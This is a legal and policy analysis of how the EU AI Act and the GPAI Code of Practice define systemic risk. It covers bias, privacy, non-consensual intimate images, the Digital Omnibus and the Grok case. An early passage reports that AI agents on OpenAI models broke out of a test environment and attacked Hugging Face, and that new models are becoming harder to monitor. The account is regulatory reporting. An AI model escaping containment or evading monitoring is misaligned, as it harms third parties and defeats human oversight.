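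Nobody describing these requests mentions discrimination, privacy or any other risk to rights, and the public descriptions all suggest that the AI Office's priorities are security and copyright. The requests may still have covered rights. A question about how a company identifies systemic risks would include them without naming them, and the AI Office could learn from the answer whether anyone had considered bias.

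Later events reinforced that direction. During the summer, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed similar breaches. In early November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

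In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January. The same people said one possible ground was a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

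These cases involve cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four specified risks, so they are consistent with the critics' fear that the mandatory list would determine enforcement priorities. The simpler explanation is that any regulator would have started with something as extraordinary as hundreds of AI agents attacking a company. Because these early cases are emergencies, they are weak evidence of how the AI Office will treat slower harms.

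In Lisbon, Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. If providers can lose track of agents that break into other firms' computers, they are even less likely to notice slower problems, such as their model marking down certain job applicants, and incident reporting will catch few harms to fundamental rights.

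Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for downstream providers to report problems. These could help because the people most likely to see a bias in practice are the recruitment software company, an employee of the model provider and perhaps an equality body. Under Measure 2.1, signatories must consider any relevant information from these reports that the AI Office passes on.

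### Pressure for wider enforcement and a review

Much of the interpretive work on the chapter so far concerns how companies organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of the wording, context and purpose of Commitment 8, which covers who within a company answers for systemic risk. It ends with priorities and a checklist for providers. The same method would suit Measure 2.1, where the ordinary meaning of "specific to" may conflict with the purpose of protecting fundamental rights.

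The AI Office's most visible recent work on rights concerns the companies and public bodies that use AI systems. In November 2026 the Commission asked for comments on the AI Office's template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. This matches the approach the drafters had favoured, in which rights are handled mainly where organisations use AI.

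Outside bodies have pressed for more on other subjects in Appendix 1.1. In October 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into the energy use of general-purpose models and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The Code gives risks to the environment the same status as risks to non-discrimination, and neither is among the four specified risks. The Ombudswoman can only make recommendations to the Commission and has no power over the companies.

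The Future Society and Pour Demain, which had signed the joint letter on rights in March 2025, wrote to EU leaders again in the autumn of 2026, together with the French organisation CeSIA. With support from Stuart Russell and others, they called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, including fines and the removal of models from the market. As Uuk describes it, the letter is mainly about cyber-attacks and loss of control. But the organisations also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify those declarations. This argument applies at least as strongly to a company's decision that bias is not a systemic risk.

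One of the critics can now raise that question in a formal role. On 16 November 2026 the members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs for the next two years. The other co-chair represents commercial interests. The members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for the Forum's advice.

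The next chance to change the Code's text would be a review. The chairs asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. They suggested a two-year cycle, which would put the first review in July 2027, but their recommendation does not bind the Commission. They also wanted the AI Office to publish guidance on compliance in the meantime. That would be the quickest way to tell companies what evidence they need before they decide that a risk to rights is not specific to their models.

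## Does the AI Act's definition of systemic risk include discrimination and privacy harms?

To issue such guidance, the AI Office would have to choose between two readings of Article 3(65). The Code's drafters adopted the narrow reading, under which a harm is a systemic risk only if it comes from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart. The Act's negotiators defended the broad reading in their letter of March 2025. Under that reading, advanced capabilities only determine which models the law covers, and the provider of a covered model must assess every large-scale harm the model may cause, whether to fundamental rights or to public safety.

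### The definition clause by clause

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". This ties the risk to the models' capabilities rather than to the models themselves. Lawmakers who only wanted to identify a group of models could have written "a risk from models with high-impact capabilities". The wording therefore favours the narrow reading, but it leaves open how exclusive the link must be. A disease specific to humans affects no other species, but people also call back injury a risk specific to nursing, although builders suffer it too.

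The risk must also have a significant impact on "the Union market", which is an odd test for harms to dignity or privacy. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) prefer a wider meaning of "market" to a purely economic one. On this reading, fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the EU's market, so widespread violations of them affect the market.

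Discrimination can pass even the economic test, because biased hiring tools stop employers from matching workers with suitable jobs and biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, doubts that the reference to the market makes much difference. The Digital Services Act refers to systemic risks "in the Union" without mentioning the market, but it has the same legal basis as the AI Act, the EU's treaty power to improve the internal market.

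The market impact can come from the models' "reach", or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Advocates of the broad reading stress "reach" because it has little to do with capability. But the word "or" joins two sources of market impact, so a risk that has its impact through reach must still be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities.

These words also have an effect under the narrow reading. An advanced capability that causes slight harm with each use could become a significant risk once millions of people use it. Surveillance by a frontier model, for example, would harm a fundamental right through an advanced capability.

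Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". Hacker and colleagues describe this as vertical spread, from a model into the services built on it, as opposed to the horizontal spread of content among a platform's users. The biased CV-screening model fits the clause well because its bias passes into every recruitment tool that uses it. The clause fits less naturally when one terrorist uses one chatbot to plan a biological attack, although the dangerous knowledge could spread into other products in the same way.

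### How close the link to advanced capabilities must be

Hacker and colleagues find three possible meanings of "specific". The strictest excludes any category of risk that weaker models also pose. It would rule out most of the risks on the Code's own mandatory list, since older models can also give some help with cyber-attacks or bioterrorism.

On a comparative reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if its level is significantly higher in them, even if weaker models also pose it to some extent. Under Article 3(2), that level depends on the probability and severity of the harm. The risk of bomb-making would qualify if a frontier model gave would-be bomb-makers much more help than its predecessors did. A risk that is roughly the same in weaker models would not qualify, however serious it is.

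The loosest meaning requires only that the most advanced models have a capability, even if weaker models have it too. The ability to write text would then qualify, and large-scale discrimination would easily count as a systemic risk. In practice, this is close to the broad reading.

The three academics conclude that the comparative meaning is correct, and their conclusion carries extra weight because they would prefer a more open definition. The comparative meaning matches Article 3(2) and fits recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capability. They reject the loosest meaning because Article 51 connects high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the term covered ordinary text generation.

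The comparative meaning only partly supports the drafters. It is a version of the narrow reading, because a risk must still be linked to advanced capabilities, but it does not exclude discrimination or privacy harms as a category. Whether a particular harm qualifies depends on evidence of how much worse advanced models make it.

### When bias falls and harm rises

A hypothetical example shows where the readings differ. Suppose an older model screens 10,000 job applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of them, or 500 people, because of their dialect. A better model is less biased and wrongly rejects only 3%, but employers use it to screen 1,000,000 applicants, so it wrongly rejects 30,000 people, sixty times as many.

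On the narrow reading, the provider can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities because those capabilities have reduced the problem. The provider must assess the risk on the broad reading, because a covered model is harming 30,000 people.

The change comes from wider use and an improved model. If employers had used the older model for all 1,000,000 applicants, it would have wrongly rejected 50,000. Wider use therefore added 49,500 wrongful rejections, and the improvement in the model prevented 20,000. The narrow reading is based on the improvement and the broad one on the total.

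The comparative test is inconclusive because Article 3(2) does not specify whose risk to measure. The probability of harm to each applicant has fallen from 5% to 3%, but the harm to the EU as a whole is far more severe.

A model's reach can also result from its capabilities. Suppose 600,000 of the applicants go through the new model only because it can handle whole applications that older models could not process. At a 3% error rate, it would wrongly reject 18,000 people who would not have faced it without its advanced abilities. The provider might fairly answer that human recruiters would have rejected many of the same people, but only testing can show whether the model causes additional harm.

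### Evidence elsewhere in the Act

Recital 110 lists "harmful bias and discrimination" and harm to privacy alongside weapons and cyber-attacks. Lawmakers are unlikely to have written this if they thought bias could never be a systemic risk, so the recital is strong evidence against excluding rights altogether. It is weaker support for the broad reading, because the comparative meaning can also explain why bias is listed, as a risk to look out for that counts where advanced models make it worse.

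Recital 111 also partly supports each side. The negotiators cited it because under it a model can present systemic risks through its reach. But it starts from the premise that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", which is much closer to the drafters' view.

Article 51 better supports the broad reading, because it lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk if it has "an impact equivalent" to that of the most advanced models, and user numbers count towards this. One benchmark in Annex XIII is 10,000 registered business users, according to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025).

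If the Commission designated a fairly weak model because a large part of the EU used it, the model could pose no systemic risks on the narrow reading, because it would lack the high-impact capabilities to which those risks must be specific. Its provider would have a duty to assess systemic risks but nothing to assess. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect.

The drafters could reply that "an impact equivalent" covers models that make up for weaker training in some other way, such as access to powerful tools. On that reading, the user numbers in Annex XIII would serve little purpose. Still, the argument mainly concerns models designated for their reach, and it does not prove that the provider of every frontier model must assess every harm to rights.

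Providers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, whether or not they are linked to advanced capabilities. It would be strange if a provider had to report a breach of equality law but had no duty to check for bias beforehand.

But Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning "of an AI system", so lawmakers did not write it only for models. Reporting a known harm is also much easier than predicting one. The definition also has no specificity condition, which slightly supports the drafters' position because it shows that lawmakers could protect rights without one when they wanted to.

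### The comparison with the Digital Services Act

The negotiators had drawn an analogy with the DSA, which requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. That threshold does not limit which risks count as systemic, and the rights covered by Article 34 include non-discrimination.

Palumbo finds the AI Act and the DSA similar in substance, since the interests they protect largely overlap. He points to recital 118 of the AI Act, which deals with models embedded in very large platforms. Under this recital, if a platform meets its risk duties under the DSA, authorities should presume that it has met the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This presumption would make little sense if the two laws addressed entirely different harms.

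Palumbo compares the protected interests, the geographical scope and how risks spread, but not the specificity condition. Hacker and colleagues consider that condition a major difference between the AI Act and the DSA, and think the DSA handles systemic risk better. The difference weakens the negotiators' analogy. The DSA was already law when they agreed on the AI Act, so they had a model for a definition without a capability test but included one.

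### What the drafting history adds

According to Carey, lawmakers added systemic risk to the Act late, after the release of ChatGPT had nearly derailed the negotiations. They were debating "foundation models" and "frontier models" at the time, which helps explain why capability is so prominent in the definition. The haste may also explain why the parts of the definition fit together so badly.

The opening of recital 110, which refers to discriminatory content and to reach, was already in the text that the member states' representatives endorsed on 2 February 2024. Concern about these harms was therefore part of the political deal rather than a late editorial addition. This and the negotiators' own account make it likely that some of them expected the rules to cover discrimination. However, the Court of Justice gives more weight to a law's wording and purpose than to what its negotiators later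 recall.

Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but left the definition of systemic risk unchanged, according to the August 2026 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, did revise the notion of a "safety component" because the old definition was not clear enough. The lack of change to the systemic risk definition is weak evidence for either side, because lawmakers may leave a text alone for many reasons.

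The evidence best supports the comparative version of the narrow reading. The broad reading gives too little weight to "specific to", and a strict narrow reading gives too little to recital 110 and Article 51. Discrimination and privacy harms are therefore covered in some cases but not all. A provider who excludes them should be able to show that its advanced model does not make them significantly worse.

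### Other harms under the two readings

The choice of reading matters most for non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Hacker and colleagues note that image models well behind the frontier already produce fake nudes. On the narrow reading, a provider could therefore argue that its advanced model adds little to the risk. The broad reading would require an assessment, but only from providers of covered models. Neither reading would cover the makers of many "nudification" apps, because their models fall outside Article 55.

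The three academics also cite the case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced such images at scale on the social network X. This was so harmful largely because the chatbot was part of a platform with a huge audience. That reach is hard to take into account under the narrow reading.

The narrow reading would probably not cover writing false news articles in bulk, because older models can already do that. It would cover a disinformation campaign that depended on a frontier model's ability to tailor arguments to each voter, if tests showed that the tailoring made the campaign much more persuasive.

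False information that a model produces by mistake is harder to classify as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of such errors fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4. They see only a "narrow road" to including these errors, for instance on the ground that a better model's mistakes sound more convincing. On the broad reading, the falling rate would not matter, since an increase in use of about 40% would offset the drop.

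Cyber-attacks qualify on both readings when a model can find and exploit weaknesses that earlier models could not. Simple phishing emails do not, because weaker models write them well enough. Even cyber offence, the drafters' clearest case, therefore includes harms that would fail their own test if a provider assessed them one by one. The drafters avoided this problem by putting cyber offence as a whole on the mandatory list, and they could have done the same with discrimination.

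Privacy risks also differ in how much they depend on a model's capability. Weaker models can repeat personal data from their training material too, but the ability to identify someone from scattered clues is more likely to improve with capability.

| Harm | Narrow reading (comparative) | Broad reading, for covered models |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in screening job applicants | Only if advanced models make it significantly worse | Yes |
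| Leaks of personal data from training material | Probably not, unless leaks increase with capability | Yes, if large-scale |
| Identifying or tracking people from scattered clues | Probably | Yes |
| NCII | Usually not | Yes |
| False news in bulk | Probably not | Yes |
| Disinformation tailored to each reader | Yes, if clearly more persuasive | Yes |
| Advanced cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Simple phishing emails | Doubtful | Yes, if large-scale |

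### What scholars conclude

Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the Act. They admit the evidence on bias is mixed. Developers have reduced some explicit bias in larger models by training them on human or AI feedback, but implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations rather than in openly prejudiced statements, seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues add that people use advanced models in more areas and trust them more, so the same degree of bias does more harm.

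This last step is open to challenge because it relies on reach to establish specificity, while the definition treats them as separate conditions. The same reasoning would make false information a systemic risk, since people also use and trust advanced models for information, yet the academics consider that a much harder case. The difference must be that error rates clearly fall with capability for false information but not for bias. Their conclusion is therefore most convincing for the kinds of bias that grow with capability, and would be much weaker for the model in the invented example, whose bias fell.

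They also cite the Code, which lists discrimination among the risks that signatories must consider. The listing shows that the drafters thought discrimination might qualify as a systemic risk, but a signatory still has to apply the specificity condition to determine whether it does.

Their main criticism is of the Act itself. They argue that lawmakers confused what a systemic risk is with which companies should have to deal with it. There can be good reasons to limit the duties to a few providers, such as sparing small firms, but this does not mean that only frontier models can cause systemic harm. They also object that a model can lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even though people use it just as much and its risks are the same. They want future versions of the Act to separate the two questions and drop the reference to the Union market.

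Hacker and colleagues make almost the same argument as the negotiators, but they propose as a reform what the negotiators described as existing law. The need for a reform suggests that the text does not fully support the negotiators' reading.

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the definition turns uncertainty about AI into a legal category and lets providers decide what it covers. He expects providers to concentrate on risks they can quantify, and gives the third draft's "demotion" of fundamental rights as an example. This is a poor example, because a gap in CV scores between groups is far easier to measure than the probability of a biological attack.

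Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow at the Chair AI Regulation in Grenoble, warns that providers could exploit the definition. His paper, summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* (2025), finds two possible interpretations, which differ on where a risk must originate and how far its effects must extend. A provider could accept that a risk is significant but deny that it is "systemic", or argue that it does not fit the Code's categories. The CV-screening provider could use the specificity condition in this way.

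Academic classifications tend to define systemic risk more widely than the Code's mandatory list. Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria: the scale of the damage, harm to society beyond the sum of individual cases, irreversibility, and complex effects that are hard to contain. Under these criteria, a biased model behind hiring tools across the EU would qualify, though a single biased answer would not. A 2024 taxonomy by Risto Uuk and colleagues has thirteen main entries and fifty contributing factors. Palumbo cites it as an example of scholars treating the Act's definition as essentially open-ended.

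*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, goes further. It treats model bias as a systemic risk that becomes relevant through wide use, whether or not the model is at the frontier. The study proposes a way to measure reach when deciding which models to classify as posing systemic risk, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Like the other classifications, it is better evidence of what experts think the law should cover than of what Article 3(65) means.

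The Cambridge Commentary, launched in April 2026, is more cautious. According to the Institute for Law & AI, its contributors set out the best arguments for each interpretation and say when they favour one. They began with Chapter V of the Act, which contains the duties for general-purpose models, but the definition of systemic risk is in Chapter I.

### Commission guidelines and the courts

The Commission came closest to an official position in its guidelines of 18 July 2025 on the scope of the duties for general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues read paragraphs 34 and 35 as assuming that high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models and exclude generic abilities to generate content. This supports the narrow reading of "capabilities". But the guidelines mainly explain which models the rules cover, including the two routes to classification in Article 51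 (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). They do not settle how much worse a harm must be in advanced models before it counts as a systemic risk.

The Commission has since issued draft guidelines on high-risk systems and final guidelines on transparency. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which covers the period up to July 2026, lists no guidelines devoted to the definition of systemic risk.

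Guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means. The Commission could not enforce the duties on these models until August 2026, so judges have had little chance to interpret the clause. A case might reach them if the Commission fined a provider for failing to assess bias and the provider challenged the fine. The provider would argue that its model is no more biased than older ones, and the Commission would have to show either that it is more biased or that it affects enough people for the risk to count as systemic.

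## Do other EU laws already cover these harms?

If the courts adopt the comparative reading, Article 55 will not cover some harms to fundamental rights, and people will depend on other laws for protection against them. The drafters named four such laws when they explained why the third draft made assessing some risks optional. In its March 2025 response, CDT found gaps in all four. Lawmakers have since amended the AI Act, so parts of that analysis are now out of date.

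| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires on rights | Does it bind a company that only supplies a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act rules for high-risk systems | Makers of AI systems for uses such as recruitment, and some organisations that use them | Risk management, checks for bias in data, some impact assessments | Only to help the system's maker comply |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone who decides why and how to process personal data | Limits on the use of personal data, impact assessments for risky processing | Yes, if it trains on personal data |
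| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Online platforms and other intermediaries, with extra duties above 45 million monthly EU users | For the largest services, a yearly assessment of risks to fundamental rights | No, unless it also runs such a service |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Companies the Commission designates as gatekeepers | No assessment of risks to rights | No, unless it is a gatekeeper |

### High-risk systems

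*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) lists recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement among the uses that make an AI system "high-risk". In the CV-screening example, the software company would therefore have to manage risks to fundamental rights and check its data for bias. Most employers using the software would have lighter duties, because only public authorities and some private organisations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

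CDT says the main gap is in Article 9, which requires the software company to address only risks it can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by providing technical information. Redesigning the tool would probably not change a model that another company trained, so CDT concludes that the rule does not cover bias in the model. Some products also use an advanced model without being high-risk. For example, a chatbot that gives careers advice probably would not count as high-risk, but it could steer speakers of a dialect towards worse-paid jobs.

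A software company can do more about a biased model than CDT acknowledges. It can test its tool with paired CVs, rewrite applications in standard language before the model scores them, or correct the scores afterwards. Meding notes that altering the input or output works even without access to the inside of a model. If such a method would remove the bias, the company can reduce the risk through the system's design, so Article 9 applies. CDT's objection is strongest where these methods cannot correct the bias, for example because it varies unpredictably from one application to the next.

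The software company is also entitled to help from the model's provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", rewrote Article 25(4) of the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must now agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the system's maker. Suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not exempt, and the Omnibus introduced fines for breaches. This partly closes the information gap that CDT complained about. But the supplier only has to help the software company comply, and a small firm may struggle to negotiate good terms with Google or OpenAI.

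The Omnibus widened a different gap by postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. In March 2025 the drafters could still expect the high-risk rules to start on the same day the Commission was due to gain its powers over model providers. For recruitment tools, the rules will now start sixteen months after that day.

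A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same system. A recruitment company could launch its tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without complying. Many companies will lose the exemption because they update their software often, but a company with a biased tool would have a reason to avoid a redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

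Until then, rejected applicants must rely mainly on equality law, which the drafters did not mention. Meding cites two EU directives from 2000, one on racial equality and one on equal treatment at work. Under these laws, discrimination can be direct even if it is unintended. Applicants who suspect discrimination can use these laws against an employer, but the laws do not require the model's provider to test anything.

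The Omnibus helps equality bodies a little by letting them obtain documents about an AI system through the authority that supervises it, which must request them from the company if necessary. But the software company does not have to produce most of the relevant documents until the high-risk rules apply.

### Privacy and the GDPR

The GDPR is the drafters' best example because it applies directly to a company that trains a model on personal data. It applies whatever the model's capabilities, so it protects people against small models as well as large ones. On the comparative reading, Article 55 probably does not cover personal data that leaks from training material, so the GDPR is the more suitable law for such leaks.

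CDT objects that people still disagree about how the GDPR's duties apply to AI models, including data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the personal data it needs. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models. As CDT describes it, the opinion sets out when the GDPR applies to a model and suggests measures that could make a model anonymous and so take it outside the GDPR. Whether a model is anonymous depends on the case, and the suggested measures are neither binding nor complete. CDT wanted the Code to make the measures standard practice.

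Such uncertainty is common in data protection law and does not by itself show that a harm is uncovered. A second set of rules from the AI Office might have added to the confusion. The more serious gap concerns what a model can infer about people. A model that stores no personal data could still be very good at identifying a stranger from holiday photos and scattered posts. The GDPR would apply to a firm that used the model to do this, but it exempts purely personal activities, so it might not apply to a private stalker. The model's provider could make the ability harder to misuse, but may have no duty under the GDPR to do so.

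Article 55 probably covers this risk, so the GDPR could sensibly cover leaks of personal data while the AI Act covers new abilities to identify and track people. But the third draft made assessment of all privacy risks optional, including those the GDPR handles badly.

The GDPR can even hinder testing for discrimination, because a company may need data on ethnic origin, which has special protection. The Omnibus therefore added Article 4a, which lets model providers use such data where it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting harmful bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias, so providers can still choose not to test for it.

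### Platforms and gatekeepers

The DSA comes closest to what the critics wanted from the Code, but CDT objects that few model providers run a service large enough that they must assess risks to fundamental rights. CDT also cites an early analysis of the first risk reports, which found that platforms had focused on their users' behavior and neglected risks from the design of their own services, including their algorithms.

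The DSA may apply to more AI companies than this suggests. The Omnibus provides for AI systems that themselves qualify as very large platforms or search engines, so a chatbot with enough users might have to assess risks to rights under the DSA. That would help with harms that grow with a system's reach, which the Code's drafters had trouble fitting into their definition. It would not help with the CV-screening model, whose effects are spread over many small recruitment tools.

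The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act against systems built into very large platforms, and against most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. Its officials can therefore examine a company's model and chatbot together. If the model and the product come from unrelated companies, as in the CV example, a national authority normally supervises the product and the AI Office supervises the model.

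When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the platform's DSA risk assessment is the "first point of entry", though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Authorities may use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies' rights of defence but makes it harder for the Commission to combine what it learns about a platform with what it learns about a model.

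CDT's criticism is strongest for the DMA. That law applies to a gatekeeper's main platform services, and CDT found no duty in it to assess or monitor risks to fundamental rights. At most, the DMA could limit the data gatekeepers use to train models, because it restricts how they combine personal data from different services without consent. It does not address discrimination or intimate images.

### Can anyone assess these harms in the model itself?

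The drafters' case for relying on other laws also assumed that harms to rights are easier to judge in a finished product. Meding's survey of research on algorithmic fairness gives this some support. Researchers have devised many numerical measures of fairness, but a score means little unless we know what decision it applies to, and some of the measures are mathematically incompatible.

Suppose a tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. If the tool picks exactly the qualified people, it makes no mistakes, but it selects 50% of one group and 30% of the other. To select 40% of each group, it would have to reject ten qualified people from the first and accept ten unqualified people from the second. Which result is fairer depends on the job and on why the groups differ, and the model's developer knows neither.

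This also allows "fairness hacking", which Meding describes as choosing whichever measure makes a system look fair. Language models add a further difficulty because their uses are not fixed in advance. Meding cites researchers who argue that such models cannot produce fair outcomes.

Article 55, however, requires providers to assess and reduce risks, which is easier than proving that a model is fair. A developer can test whether its model treats people differently without knowing which jobs they are applying for. In the test with paired CVs, the two versions differ only in dialect, so the groups have identical qualifications and the conflict between fairness measures largely disappears. The research on dialect prejudice that CDT cites compared models of different sizes, which is the kind of evidence the comparative reading calls for. According to Meding, other researchers have applied standard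 fairness measures to language models used for classification.

A six-point gap in such a test shows that dialect affects a model's scores, but whether anyone loses a job as a result depends on the employer's cut-off and how much weight the employer gives the scores. A benchmark in English may also miss a bias against speakers of a Polish dialect. The results are most useful as a warning to downstream companies, which can then run tests with their own applicants and settings.

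Other harms depend much less on context. Sexual images of children are unlawful in almost any product, so a developer can search its training data for them without knowing how anyone will use the model. For intimate images of adults, the consent of the person shown matters. A developer cannot test the model for consent, but it can check whether the model will undress a person in a photo on request.

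A recital to the Omnibus lists safeguards against both kinds of image. The model's developer can clean the training data and train the model to refuse requests, whereas filters, usage limits and ways to report abuse belong mainly to the product. The Code's drafters accepted a similar mix for the four mandatory risks. For instance, the harm a manipulative model does depends heavily on who uses it and on whom, yet every signatory must assess manipulation.

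Meding adds that the legal boundary between a model and a system is unsettled. A recital to the AI Act gives adding a user interface as an example of what turns a model into a system. Making the product's maker responsible for harms would still cover a company that runs a chatbot on its own model.

### Grok and the sexualised images

xAI's chatbot Grok provided a test of these laws soon after the Code came out. In late December 2025, X, the social network that shares an owner with xAI, introduced a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok. People used it to undress women and children in photographs, and shared the results on the platform. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, put the number of non-consensual intimate images in the millions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual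 abuse, which comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and is not an official count.

Seck and Maier (2026) report in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that authorities opened investigations into X under both the DSA and the GDPR almost at once. The Commission announced its DSA investigation in January 2026, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own inquiry that month.

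Results have taken much longer. Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome of the Commission's investigation on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Her article, which concentrates on the DSA, mentions no decision under the GDPR. In Britain, Ofcom had only just reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*. The same report describes new restrictions on Grok but cites Reuters findings that the chatbot still produced sexualised images when users said the people shown had not consented.

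As written, the DSA covered the harm. Seck and Maier, who work for CDT Europe, note that a very large platform must assess the risks of a new feature before releasing it. They think it "more than likely" that X had not made a good-faith assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, the main failure was in compliance and enforcement, which supports the drafters' view that a suitable law already existed.

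Seck and Maier also show where that view fails. The DSA applied to Grok because it was part of a very large platform, but it does not apply to a separate "nudification" app. The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes does not prevent such images or help the people in them. From 2027 an EU directive will require member states to make it a crime to produce and publish such images. The directive targets the people who make the images but does not settle what developers must do to prevent them.

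Lawmakers filled part of this gap. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 contained no ban on these tools. The Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026. The final ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

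For companies that sell or launch a system, the ban applies in two situations:

- the system's purpose is to make such material;
- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

Users break the law only if they use a system for that purpose. The ban applies regardless of a model's training compute or a platform's size, so it covers small apps that fall outside both Article 55 and the DSA's duties for large platforms. It does not forbid developers from building the underlying ability, and it does not cover companies that only supply a model to others. It may also not cover many of the Grok images, because they showed women in bikinis and the ban applies only to images of exposed intimate parts or explicit activity.

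The Omnibus only partly supports either side. Lawmakers cited an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition", which suggests that existing law was inadequate when the Code's drafters relied on it. But they applied the new rule to systems, as the drafters would have preferred, and did not change model providers' duties under Article 55. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make the Code generally valid through an implementing act and thereby extend it to companies that refuse to sign.

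The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Also on 2 December, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. It is also taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

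Early enforcement looks patchy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The AI Office is responsible for Grok because Grok is part of X, so gaps in national enforcement matter more for standalone nudification apps.

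The Code played no visible part in the response. As a signatory of the safety chapter, xAI had to consider intimate images and child abuse material, but it could have dropped both by arguing that they were not specific to advanced models. Seck and Maier criticise this discretion.

If the Code had put these images on the mandatory list, xAI would have had to test a covered model for them and set a limit before release. The AI Office could not have enforced this in January 2026, because its powers began only in August. A voluntary code also might not have changed X's behaviour, since X had left Grok out of its reports under the DSA, which is binding. But a mandatory item would have been easier to enforce later, because a missing test is easier to prove than X's failure to treat Grok as part of its platform.

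## Did the Code favour catastrophic risks over harms already observed?

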